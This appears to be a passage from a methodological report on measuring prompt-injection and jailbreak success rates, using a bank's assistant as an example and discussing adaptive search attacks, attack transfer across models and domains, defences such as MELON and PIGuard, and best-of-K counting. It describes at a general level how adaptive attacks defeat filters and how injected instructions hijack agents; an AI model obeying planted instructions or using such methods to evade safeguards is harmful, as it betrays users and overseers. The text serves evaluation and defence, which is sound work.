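If the bank wanted to know how often its assistant gives the wrong opening hours, an average over ordinary customers would do, because customers don't choose their questions to make it fail. Attackers do. Suppose the bank somehow knew how well five *attack families*, or groups of related methods, work against its assistant:

| Attack family (invented figures) | Share of objectives achieved |
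|---|---|
| Rewording a forbidden request | 5% |
| Claiming to have authority | 10% |
| Switching to an unusual language or format | 10% |
| Persuasion over several messages | 15% |
| Instructions planted in a document | 60% |

The team tested only persuasion and got a 15% success rate, close to the average of 20%. But an attacker who discovers that documents work will use them and succeed 60% of the time. A study that tested only one of the other four attack families would report 15% or less.

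Let $\alpha_f$ be the success rate of attack family $f$ and $q_f$ the share of real attacks that use it. The average success rate is $\sum_f q_f\,\alpha_f$ and the worst case is $\max_f \alpha_f$. The average suits some purposes, such as forecasting next month's losses from attackers who don't change their methods. It is a poor guide to security because the $q_f$ change as soon as attackers learn what works.

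An attacker who can try all five families on every objective achieves at least 60% of the objectives, and perhaps many more. If the other four families succeed only where documents also succeed, the total stays at 60%. If the families succeed independently, the total is 74%, and if no two families succeed on the same objective, it is 100%. The bank can't tell which of these is true from the five rates alone. It would need to know which objectives each family achieved.

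The two quantities were far apart in the Arena. Of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, 0.5% succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 counted scenarios. The 0.5% is an average over skilled and unskilled attackers and over good and bad ideas, while the 13 scenarios are those that a large, motivated crowd could break in a few weeks.

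Leaving out an attack family can only lower the worst case that a study finds, but chance can raise it. Suppose all five families had the same true rate of 15%, and the team tried each one on 40 objectives. The highest of the five measured rates would then be about 22% on average, because the team would be selecting the family whose rate chance had raised the most. The team can correct for this by rerunning the winning attack on cases that weren't used to choose it.

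### Attacks made for the target

CAISI did something close to this. The strongest attack already available in AgentDojo hijacked the agent 11% of the time. The strongest attack that the red teamers had tailored to the model succeeded 81% of the time on the held-out user tasks. It was the same agent in the same simulated workplace, and only the attack had changed. (The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other environments, which bears on the separate question of domains.)

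The model resisted the old attacks much better than the previous version did, so anyone who reran last year's test would also have seen a real improvement and might have wrongly concluded from the 11% that the problem was nearly solved. The 81% is too old to be evidence about current models, but the jump from 11% clearly shows that a fixed test can become outdated.

AgentDojo's original attacks are *static*, meaning they are fixed in advance and don't change in response to the target's defences. In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target responds. CAISI compared the two kinds of attack on one model, and Nasr et al. compared them on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

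Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one came to working, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to find helpful changes of wording;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress;
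- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts;
- a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These were all existing ideas. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the methods they thought most likely to work and gave them plenty of computing power.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the attack success rates first published for the majority were near zero. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, attacks succeeded on every HarmBench case. PIGuard, a filter that scans incoming text for injections, did better than most, with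 an attack success rate of 71%.

It would be unfair to compare these rates only with the ones in the original publications, which often used other models and tests. But the search was also run alongside a standard static attack on a subset of 80 AgentDojo cases, with the same models and defences:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
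|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

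The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Zero successes in 80 cases gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the attack's success rate. That bound is sound for the static attack, but the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. More static cases would have tightened the bound without bringing it closer to the search result.

Part of the gap comes from repeated attempts. The search could query the target up to 800 times on each case and needed only one success, while the static attack used one fixed template. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, though real attackers can also keep trying.

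Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so "most" refers to those 12, not to defences in general. They also set out to test whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so a 90% success rate doesn't predict how often ordinary criminals will succeed. They accept that filters can still help stop unsophisticated attacks.

Even a strong adaptive method can miss many vulnerabilities. In 29 scenarios attacked by both the human competition and the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Testing with the search alone would have made nearly a third of these scenarios look secure.

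Much of the human advantage probably came from having many people with different ideas, so this doesn't prove that people are better attackers than software. Hundreds of participants could attempt each scenario, while the search essentially got one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best reached 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

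### How large is the gap?

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on two small open models while developing their own defence, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. On Qwen3-4B, they tested seven existing defences against five static attack families and six adaptive attacks, and recorded the highest static and highest adaptive attack success rates for each defence. Averaged across the defences, the highest rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

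The defences that looked best in the static test showed some of the largest rises in attack success. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had each kept the success rate below 6% for every family of static attacks. Under the most effective adaptive attack, their rates were 50%, 30% and 25%, respectively.

These pairs of numbers are not directly comparable, however. The static rates come from 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40. They picked those 40 because a simple attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. PIGuard's 50% is 20 of those 40. If it had resisted adaptive attack on all the other 380, its rate over the full set would be $20/420$, or 4.8%, which is no higher than its worst static result. That is very unlikely, but the figures alone don't rule it out. The direction of the gap agrees with the other evidence,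 but its size is uncertain.

Comparisons among the six adaptive attacks are safer because all six used the same 40 cases. Against Qwen3-4B with no defence, their success rates ranged from 17.5% to 57.5%. The rates varied this much even though all six attacks target the same kind of weakness, so describing a test as "adaptive" is not enough to show how effective the attack is.

The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. Two of the defences that they tested, DataSentinel and MELON, swap places:

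| Attack on Qwen3-4B | Successes against DataSentinel | Successes against MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Branching search that prunes weak attempts | 3 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Evolutionary search | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

A buyer would choose DataSentinel from the first row alone but MELON from the second alone. If the samples are treated as independent, the gap in the first row is larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap in the second falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

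### Does the attacker know too much?

Adaptive tests can seem unfair to the defence because the attacker often knows how the defence works, sees how the target responds, and can try again hundreds of times. A real criminal may have none of these advantages, so the high success rates may not apply to real attacks.

Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design, a convention that Nasr and colleagues trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The reasoning is that designs leak, so a system that depends on a secret design will not stay safe for long.

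They also measured how much knowing about the defence helped the attacker in one case, against MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, the instruction must have come from the outside data. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search beat MELON 95% of the time with full information about the defence and 76% of the time with none, so secrecy helped but left the agent far from secure.

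The human participants beat every challenge without knowing whether it had a defence. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and then try again. The search against the filters received even more feedback, including the filter's confidence score. These results are therefore good evidence that attackers don't need to know a defence's design, but they don't show that attackers can succeed without feedback.

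How much feedback a real attacker gets depends on the attack route. Someone chatting with the bank's assistant sees every reply and can adjust the next message, while someone who hides instructions in an invoice may see nothing unless the money arrives. Arena participants had much more information, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the resulting rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

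The median number of queries before the first success also varied in the 80-case test, from 13 to 110 depending on the model and the defence. These figures cover only the cases where the search succeeded. A bank might notice 110 strange messages from one customer but could easily miss 13.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the real target can still practise on a home-made copy, because many assistants use a model that anyone can pay to use, and some filters are free to download. But an attack perfected on the copy may not work on the real target.

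The objection is therefore a good reason to state the attacker's access precisely, as part of the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ in the threat model. It is a weaker reason to fall back on static attacks, which are also unrealistic because they model an attacker who never learns from failure.

### Attacks that carry over

Some of the Arena's attacks *transferred* widely, meaning that they worked on targets or in domains for which nobody had developed them. This is the best evidence that a study of one attack method has some value for predicting the results of others. It would have almost none if every target needed its own attack.

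Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all lightly edited versions of one template from a single participant. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models, exposing a weakness shared by models from several companies.

That is coverage, not a success rate. The grouping included only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the same template failed. It also came after the competition, when it was clear which ideas had worked, so a team choosing one template in advance could not have counted on choosing that one.

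The rerun of 2,679 successful attacks is more informative, because it has a denominator. It covered all 13 models from the competition and two others. The results were lopsided:

| Attacks that had originally beaten | Success rate when rerun on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | Over 10% on every other model except Opus 4.5, where it was 1% to 5% |
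| Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Successful attacks usually transferred from stronger models to weaker ones, but rarely from weaker to stronger. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, whereas weak models also fall for cruder tricks.

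Part of the pattern may have arisen because participants in the competition could take an attack that had succeeded on one model and adapt it for another. Some of the attacks that beat Opus may have been developed on several easier models first, which would explain why they worked on those models too. Only 44 attacks beat Opus, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the number of independent ideas is probably smaller.

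The name of an attack method predicts much less about whether an attack will work than the attack's past results do. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 general strategies. The most successful one, which imitates the agent's own reasoning, worked in only 4.3% of the attempts that used it. It ranked among the top three for each of the three groups of models they compared, but the other leading strategies differed from group to group. Labels such as "multi-turn persuasion" or "planted instructions" therefore leave out much of what determines a study's result, including who wrote the attack and which systems it had already worked against.

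### If the bank can afford only one attack

The transfer results suggest starting with an attack that has beaten the most robust comparable target rather than a popular attack with a high success rate on a weak model, even if the popular attack's published rate is higher.

This is because a failure of the stronger attack is more informative. Suppose it achieves 60% of objectives against an ordinary assistant and 5% against an unusually robust one. A failure on one objective is then $0.95/0.40 \approx 2.4$ times as likely if the assistant is robust. Suppose a weaker attack achieves 10% and 1%. Its failure is only $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$ times as likely if the assistant is robust, because it would probably have failed against an ordinary assistant too. With these invented figures, the bank would need about nine independent failures of the weak attack to learn as much as from one failure of the strong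 one.

A success, by contrast, is worse news for the bank when the attack is crude than when it takes an expert, because it means almost anyone could break the assistant. Crude attacks are also cheap, so it makes sense to run one before paying for anything better, but it is a mistake to stop testing if it fails.

Strong attacks also go out of date. The Arena's organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models, so developers can train against them. An attack that beat the best model of 2025 may fail on a 2026 model because the developer has already seen it. That failure would not show that the newer model resists new attacks of equal quality. The team should start from the borrowed attack and revise it against the bank's own assistant, which makes it adaptive again.

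A good record in one family of attacks is also weak evidence about another family. The Arena's attacks all hid instructions in data the agent read. The best of them would be a sensible choice for testing whether the assistant obeys a malicious invoice, but they may not suit a test of whether a customer can talk it into waiving a fee, which is a different kind of attack.

### Testing on families held back

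The most direct way to find out whether a result holds for other attack methods is to keep some families of attacks out of development and test on them afterwards. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, held out attackers' goals instead, training an attack generator on some goals and testing it on others. A study by He and colleagues held out attack families to test whether a defence trained on some kinds of attack would stop others.

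In a pilot experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to resist attacks generated by a reinforcement-learning attacker, then tested it on five families of static attacks left out of training. The average attack success rate across the five fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so some of the protection carried over, but one family's rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An evolutionary search attack, also left out of training, still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 57.5%.

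Even the improvement in the average may overstate how well the defence works against unseen attacks. The attacker found two templates that worked and mostly produced variations on them. These templates correspond to two of the five held-back families, so the training data in effect covered part of the test.

For their final defence, He and colleagues rewarded the attacker for using strategies it had not yet used. A version trained only on a few static attacks let through 26.0% of the held-back static attacks and 50.0% of those from the evolutionary search. Training on the more varied attacks reduced these rates to 4.2% and 17.5%. Rewarding the model for checking each action against the user's request, and for completing that request, reduced them further, to 2.9% and 7.5%.

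These results are encouraging evidence that the defence protects against more than one attack method, but its developers ran the tests. The 7.5% is 3 of 40 cases (95% Wilson interval 2.6% to 19.9%). No human attackers took part, and several of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests.

The pilot experiment affects how the bank should retest its assistant. Suppose the supplier studies the six successful conversations, trains the assistant to resist them, and asks the team to repeat the test. The team uses the same multi-turn method, and the success rate drops from 15% to 2%. The assistant may have become more secure in general, or it may have learned to recognise one style of attack while remaining as vulnerable to others, or slightly more so. Repeating the same method can't show which happened, so the team would have to use a family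 of attacks that the supplier did not train against.

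## Does a result from one deployment domain hold for others?

A bank uses a language model for customer support, and that system has just had a security test. The bank's engineers now want to use the same model to write code, and a manager asks whether the coding assistant needs its own test.

The 15% figure describes the model working with the support desk's tools, data and instructions, most of which change when the model moves to the engineers' computers.

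### What changes with the domain

| | Customer support | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up accounts, start a transfer | Run commands, edit files |
| Where an attacker can put text | The chat, uploaded documents | Code comments, configuration files, proposed changes from outsiders |
| System prompt | Rules about fees and identity checks | Rules about the codebase and which commands need approval |
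| Users' language | Everyday language, perhaps several languages | Code and technical English |
| Harm | A leaked balance, a fraudulent transfer | A hidden backdoor, a stolen password |
| Resemblance to safety training | Unknown | Unknown |

A system's tools limit what an attacker can gain. An assistant that cannot move money won't make a fraudulent transfer, however easily the model is manipulated. Browser agents, at the other extreme, can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Anthropic gives this range of actions as one reason they are exposed to attack.

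Which actions count as harmful also depends on the domain. If the support assistant downloads a program and runs it, that is a serious failure, but a coding assistant may do this several times a day. A rule against running downloaded programs would protect customer support but make the coding assistant nearly useless. For the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, the attack aimed to make an agent sorting emails mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read. An agent can't recognise that kind of attack from the type of action alone.

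The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. Developers train models to resist attacks, and a model probably resists them better in situations that resemble its training. But customers seldom know what the training covered, so the bank can't tell which of its two assistants is used in situations more like those it was trained on.

These differences can raise or lower the attack success rate. Suppose attacks make the coding assistant's model issue a harmful command 30% of the time, twice the customer-support rate of 15%. If an engineer has to approve each command, and engineers catch two-thirds of the harmful ones, attacks on the whole system succeed 10% of the time. The coding assistant is then safer than customer support, even though attacks on its model succeed more often. If the engineers approve everything without reading it, the rate returns to 30%.

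The Arena measured models without most such protections. Its organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters some apply by default, so a product with good filters could do better than the Arena's rates suggest. A product could also do worse, for example if it lets an attacker try again over several turns, which the Arena did not allow.

### Attacks that crossed domains

The best evidence that results carry over comes from CAISI. The attacks its red teamers developed in AgentDojo's simulated workplace also succeeded in the travel, Slack and banking environments. CAISI concluded that real attackers may not need detailed information about the environment they are attacking. Someone who has never seen the bank's systems could therefore develop an attack on an ordinary email assistant and then use it against the bank.

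The four environments differ in subject matter, but in each one a text-based agent calls simulated tools, and CAISI used the same model throughout. The result is therefore good evidence about whether a finding from workplace email holds for travel bookings, but much weaker evidence about whether it holds for an agent that writes software or operates a screen.

The Arena offers a little evidence that attacks can transfer between deployment domains. The template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios must have succeeded in at least two of the three settings, because none had more than 18 scenarios. Most attacks probably transfer less well.

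### Rates that changed with the setting

In the Arena overall, 4.82% of attack attempts succeeded in tool use, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. If the bank had only the coding figure and used it to estimate the tool-use rate, its estimate would be almost 50% too low.

Not every model followed that order. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern at much lower rates, 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in tool use. Dziemian and colleagues describe Opus 4.5 as the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting, but by their own figures Gemini is a second exception. A tool-use rate therefore can't be converted into a computer-use rate by a fixed factor.

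The most effective strategies also differed between settings. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies in each setting, and only one, which involved hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared on more than one list. A team that tested a coding agent using only the strategies that worked against a shopping assistant could easily miss the coding agent's main weakness.

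It is tempting to conclude that coding is the safest domain, but the three rates differ for reasons other than the domain:

- The models were not the same. Three of the 13 could not process images, so nobody could test them in computer use. At least one of these, Kimi K2, was more vulnerable than average, with a rate of 4.8% against about 3.2% for the whole competition.
- The scenarios were not equally realistic. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, while many tool-use scenarios relied on a language model or prewritten text to imitate the tools' output. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding transcripts may have looked more like the models' safety training.
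- Participants chose where to attack, so the settings received different amounts of effort and perhaps different amounts of skill.

If realism explains the low coding rate, an equally realistic test of tool use might also have produced a low rate. The organisers plan to collect real transcripts for the other settings in future competitions, which should help distinguish between the two explanations.

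The ranking of models may carry over between domains better than the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 in both tool use and computer use. But these were the least and most robust models in the competition, so almost any fair test would put them in the same order. It would be riskier to assume that two models with similar rates in one domain keep their order in another.

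### Thousands of attempts, eight scenarios

The published 95% interval for computer use, 2.96% to 3.31%, is about as wide as the textbook formula would give for 38,000 independent attempts. But the attempts covered only eight scenarios, so the narrow interval does not settle questions about domains.

Let $k$ be the number of scenarios, $n$ the total number of attempts, $p$ the average success rate and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true success rate from one scenario to the next. If each scenario gets the same number of attempts, the standard error of the average for scenarios of this kind satisfies approximately

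$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The published intervals are consistent with the second term alone. If $\tau$ is 3 percentage points, so that some scenarios almost never fail and others fail perhaps one time in ten, the first term for computer use is about 140 times as large as the second. Collecting another 38,000 attempts on the same eight scenarios would therefore barely change the total.

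| Setting | Scenarios | Success rate | Published 95% interval | 95% interval for similar scenarios, if $\tau$ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% | 3.3% to 6.3% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% | 0.6% to 5.6% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% | 0.9% to 4.2% |

The intervals in the last column use a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96 to allow for the small number of scenarios. They are still a little too narrow for tool use and coding, because the organisers excluded four pilot scenarios, all from those two settings.

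The true spread could be smaller or larger than the assumed 3 points. At 3 points, the gap between tool use and coding is about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to count as significant. The gap between tool use and computer use is only 1.3 standard errors, so a different set of eight computer-use scenarios could plausibly have put computer use first.

The published intervals are correct for the success rate on the scenarios tested. The bank wants to know about its own scenarios, so it has to use the wider kind of interval.

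### Two tests of Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports tests of the same model in several settings, and its computer-use result appears to contradict the Arena's. With *extended thinking*, a mode in which the model reasons at length before responding, no computer-use attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. In the Arena, computer use was one of the model's weaker settings.

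A VentureBeat article about developers' security tests makes the comparison harder by mislabelling Opus 4.5's tool-use results as coding results. The attack success rates it reports, 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests tool use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark, and Bathgate's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* adds that the model had thinking turned on.

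The system card gives a 10.0% attack success rate for coding after 200 attempts in the same mode. A company using the mislabelled figures to choose a coding assistant would have thought attacks succeeded six times as often, with half as many attempts.

With the labels corrected, and without any safeguards added in coding or computer use, the results are:

| Setting | Attack | Thinking | One attempt | Many attempts |
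|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | ART benchmark | On | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 |
| Coding | Shade | On | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 |
| Coding | Shade | Off | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 |
| Computer use | Shade | On | 0.0% | 0.0% after 200 |
| Computer use | Shade | Off | 0.71% | 28.6% after 200 |

Shade is an automated adaptive attacker made by Gray Swan. It combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red teamers.

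Thinking probably explains much of the disagreement. The Arena ran Opus 4.5 with thinking off, and the system card also shows a weakness in computer use in that mode, with an attack success rate of 28.6% after 200 attempts. Thinking also reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt rates, from 28.4% to 14.2% in computer use and from 29.9% to 17.7% in coding. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful Arena attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without thinking and 30% with it.

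Even so, the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because it probably comes from only 14 scenarios. Anthropic does not give the number of computer-use scenarios, but every 200-attempt rate in that test is a whole number of fourteenths (28.6%, for example, is 4 in 14). Zero successes in 14 gives a 95% upper bound of 19%, so the same attacker might still have broken nearly one in five new scenarios of the same kind. The results with thinking on and off also differ in only four scenarios, all in the same direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.13.

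The Arena's figures for Opus 4.5 are also based on few successful attacks, about 60 across 13 scenarios. The difference between 0.6% and 1.1% could depend on two or three scenarios where participants happened to find an attack that worked.

Thinking doesn't explain why tool use looks like the model's worst setting in the system card but not in the Arena. Several differences in design could:

- *The attacks.* ART uses a fixed set of attacks that Gray Swan selected because they had worked on many models. The Arena's rate includes every participant's failed experiments, so a single ART attack should succeed more often than a typical Arena attempt.
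- *The attacker.* Software carried out the attacks in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, while people carried them out in the Arena.
- *The definition of success.* Most Arena scenarios also required the agent to hide the attack from the user. The system card mentions no such requirement for its tests.
- *The scenarios.* The two sources used different tasks, with different interfaces and different target actions.

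The use of ART attacks in only one domain is enough to rule out ranking domains from the system card. The tool-use figure comes from these attacks, which were chosen for their strength, while the coding and computer-use figures come from Shade, so the attack changes along with the setting. The card is better suited to comparing models within a setting. With thinking on, Shade's success rate against Sonnet 4.5 after 200 attempts was 70.0% in coding and 85.7% in computer use, both far higher than against Opus 4.5.

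### The next models

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had "fully saturated" the computer-use test and that the company would develop stronger attacks. Its next system card, for Opus 4.6, appeared in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding, even after 200 attempts. In computer use with extended thinking, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

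The computer-use rate rose from 0% to 78.6% in less than three months. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or the attacks may have been stronger, and the two rates alone can't show which. Either way, a company that concluded from the 0% rate for Opus 4.5 that computer use was solved would have been wrong about the next version, and it could not have learned this from the coding result for Opus 4.6.

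The July 2026 results for Opus 5 are much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a general prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios.

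The browser result, zero in 129 scenarios, comes from a single domain. It gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% for similar scenarios, far tighter than the 19% bound for Opus 4.5 in computer use. But it covers Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, which has defences outside the model. Anthropic's Chrome extension, for example, already had a special system prompt and a classifier that looks for attacks. If the bank built its own browser agent on Opus 5, the agent would lack those defences, and the result would not apply even though the domain was the same.

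The bank also cannot assume that added defences always help by a similar amount. In the 2025 computer-use test, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.5 with thinking off from 28.6% to 14.3%. For Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with safeguards. If there were 14 scenarios, these are changes of two scenarios and one scenario, so the test was too small to measure the effect of the safeguards well.

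### Settings that few studies test

A bank looking for published results in its own domain may find that researchers have concentrated on a different one. Dziemian and colleagues compared the Arena with eight earlier benchmarks for agent security. Six covered only tool use and two covered only computer use, so none covered coding.

Developers also differ in what they publish. In a 2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat counted prompt-injection tests in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It counted one setting for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one for Meta's Llama models and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. A company could not use those documents to compare these developers' models as coding assistants.

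Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 red-teaming studies, selecting only from those that had released code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested a single agent, and six tested several agents working together. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they reviewed used single agents. The studies also focused less on attacks that persist from one session to the next and on attacks against the people who supervise agents. Baek and colleagues stress that these counts describe the selected studies. The review sorts studies by the structure of the agent system, so it doesn't show whether banking, for example, gets more or less testing than health care.

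The shortage of multi-agent studies would matter to the bank if its support assistant handed difficult cases to a second agent that checks for fraud. Two of the six multi-agent studies show how poorly a result from one setting might apply to another. In one, the attacker intercepted messages between agents, and agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. The other measured how much personal data leaked from one agent to another, and chains were generally among the safer arrangements. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms. The bank would need to know which attack it was worried about before using either result.

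A test may cover a different domain even when its name matches. AgentDojo has a banking environment, but its users are honest, whereas the bank's team posed as dishonest customers. Even for a bank mainly worried about planted instructions, the environment's attack success rate would be an uncertain estimate, because the original version has only nine attacker goals.

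## How much of the success rate comes from counting and judging?

Suppose two teams attack the bank's assistant with the same method and the same 40 objectives, but one reports a 15% success rate and the other 80%. The assistant may have behaved identically in both tests. One team may have made a single attempt per objective, while the other made ten and counted an objective as a success if any attempt worked. Two teams can also score identical transcripts differently because their judges define success differently.

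### One attempt or the best of many

A *one-shot* rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A *best-of-K* rate is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts does. If each attempt at an objective succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, an attempt fails 99 times in 100. The chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%.

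For a whole study, the gap between the two rates depends on how $p$ varies from one objective to the next. Both assistants below have the same one-shot rate:

| Invented assistant | One attempt | At least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Six objectives always succeed, the other 34 never do | 15% | 15% |
| All 40 objectives succeed 15% of the time | 15% | 80% |

A team therefore can't convert a one-shot result into a best-of-ten rate. Putting the average $p$ into the formula gives only an upper limit, which the actual rate reaches when every objective is equally vulnerable.

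Real agents fall between the two rows. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack on its five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance each time, practically all would have succeeded at least once, so some must have failed almost every time. Anthropic's tool-use results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. A uniform 4.7% chance per attempt would give a 99% success rate after a hundred attempts, but the published rate is 63.0%.

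CAISI argues that multiple attempts give a more realistic estimate of risk when an attacker can easily repeat an attack. A customer who chats with the bank's assistant can start again as often as the bank allows, so a best-of-$K$ rate makes sense. Someone who plants instructions in an invoice may get only one chance before a clerk notices, so the one-shot rate is more realistic. $K$ is part of the threat model, and a team should choose it before seeing the results.

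### One output against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on each prompt, generated one response using the final string, and judged that response. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight responses from each, 392 in all. A scoring model then selected the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one.

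The 31% is therefore a one-shot rate and the 89% is in effect a best-of-392 rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 chances too, using the strings it produced along the way.

They also reran the experiment, taking 49 samples from each combination of settings. The one-shot rate stayed at around 20% for most combinations. This is below the 31% reported for GCG, although the two figures come from different experiments. The best-of-49 rate rose steeply with *temperature*, the main setting that controls randomness. At higher temperatures, some prompts that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, while others worked less often. The average barely changed, but many prompts now had a small chance of success, which adds up over 49 samples. Most of the method's apparent effectiveness came from sampling repeatedly at a setting that made the model's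 responses vary.

Other jailbreaks that researchers score on the best of many attempts may also owe some of their success to the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The same prompts had a one-shot success rate of 31% in the original study, where the best of the 17 jailbreaks tested reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%.

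The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the comparison is rough. Many of the 160 prompts were also not clearly harmful, which makes it easier for any method to succeed. But the result gives a useful minimum standard for new attacks. An attack scored on the best of 50 attempts ought to succeed more often than making the plain request 50 times.

Readers often can't check which rule a study used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the ASR were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. The term "Top-1" also has two meanings. Some researchers count a goal as achieved if any of several attacks works on it. Others calculate each attack's success rate across all goals and report the highest rate. The second method can give a much lower figure.

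### Requiring an attack to work every time

Best-of-K counting treats an attack that worked once in ten tries the same as one that worked all ten times. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, propose the opposite rule: a jailbreak prompt counts as a success only if the judge returns a harmful verdict on all $k$ evaluations. They tested four attacks on five open models with two versions of Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful content.

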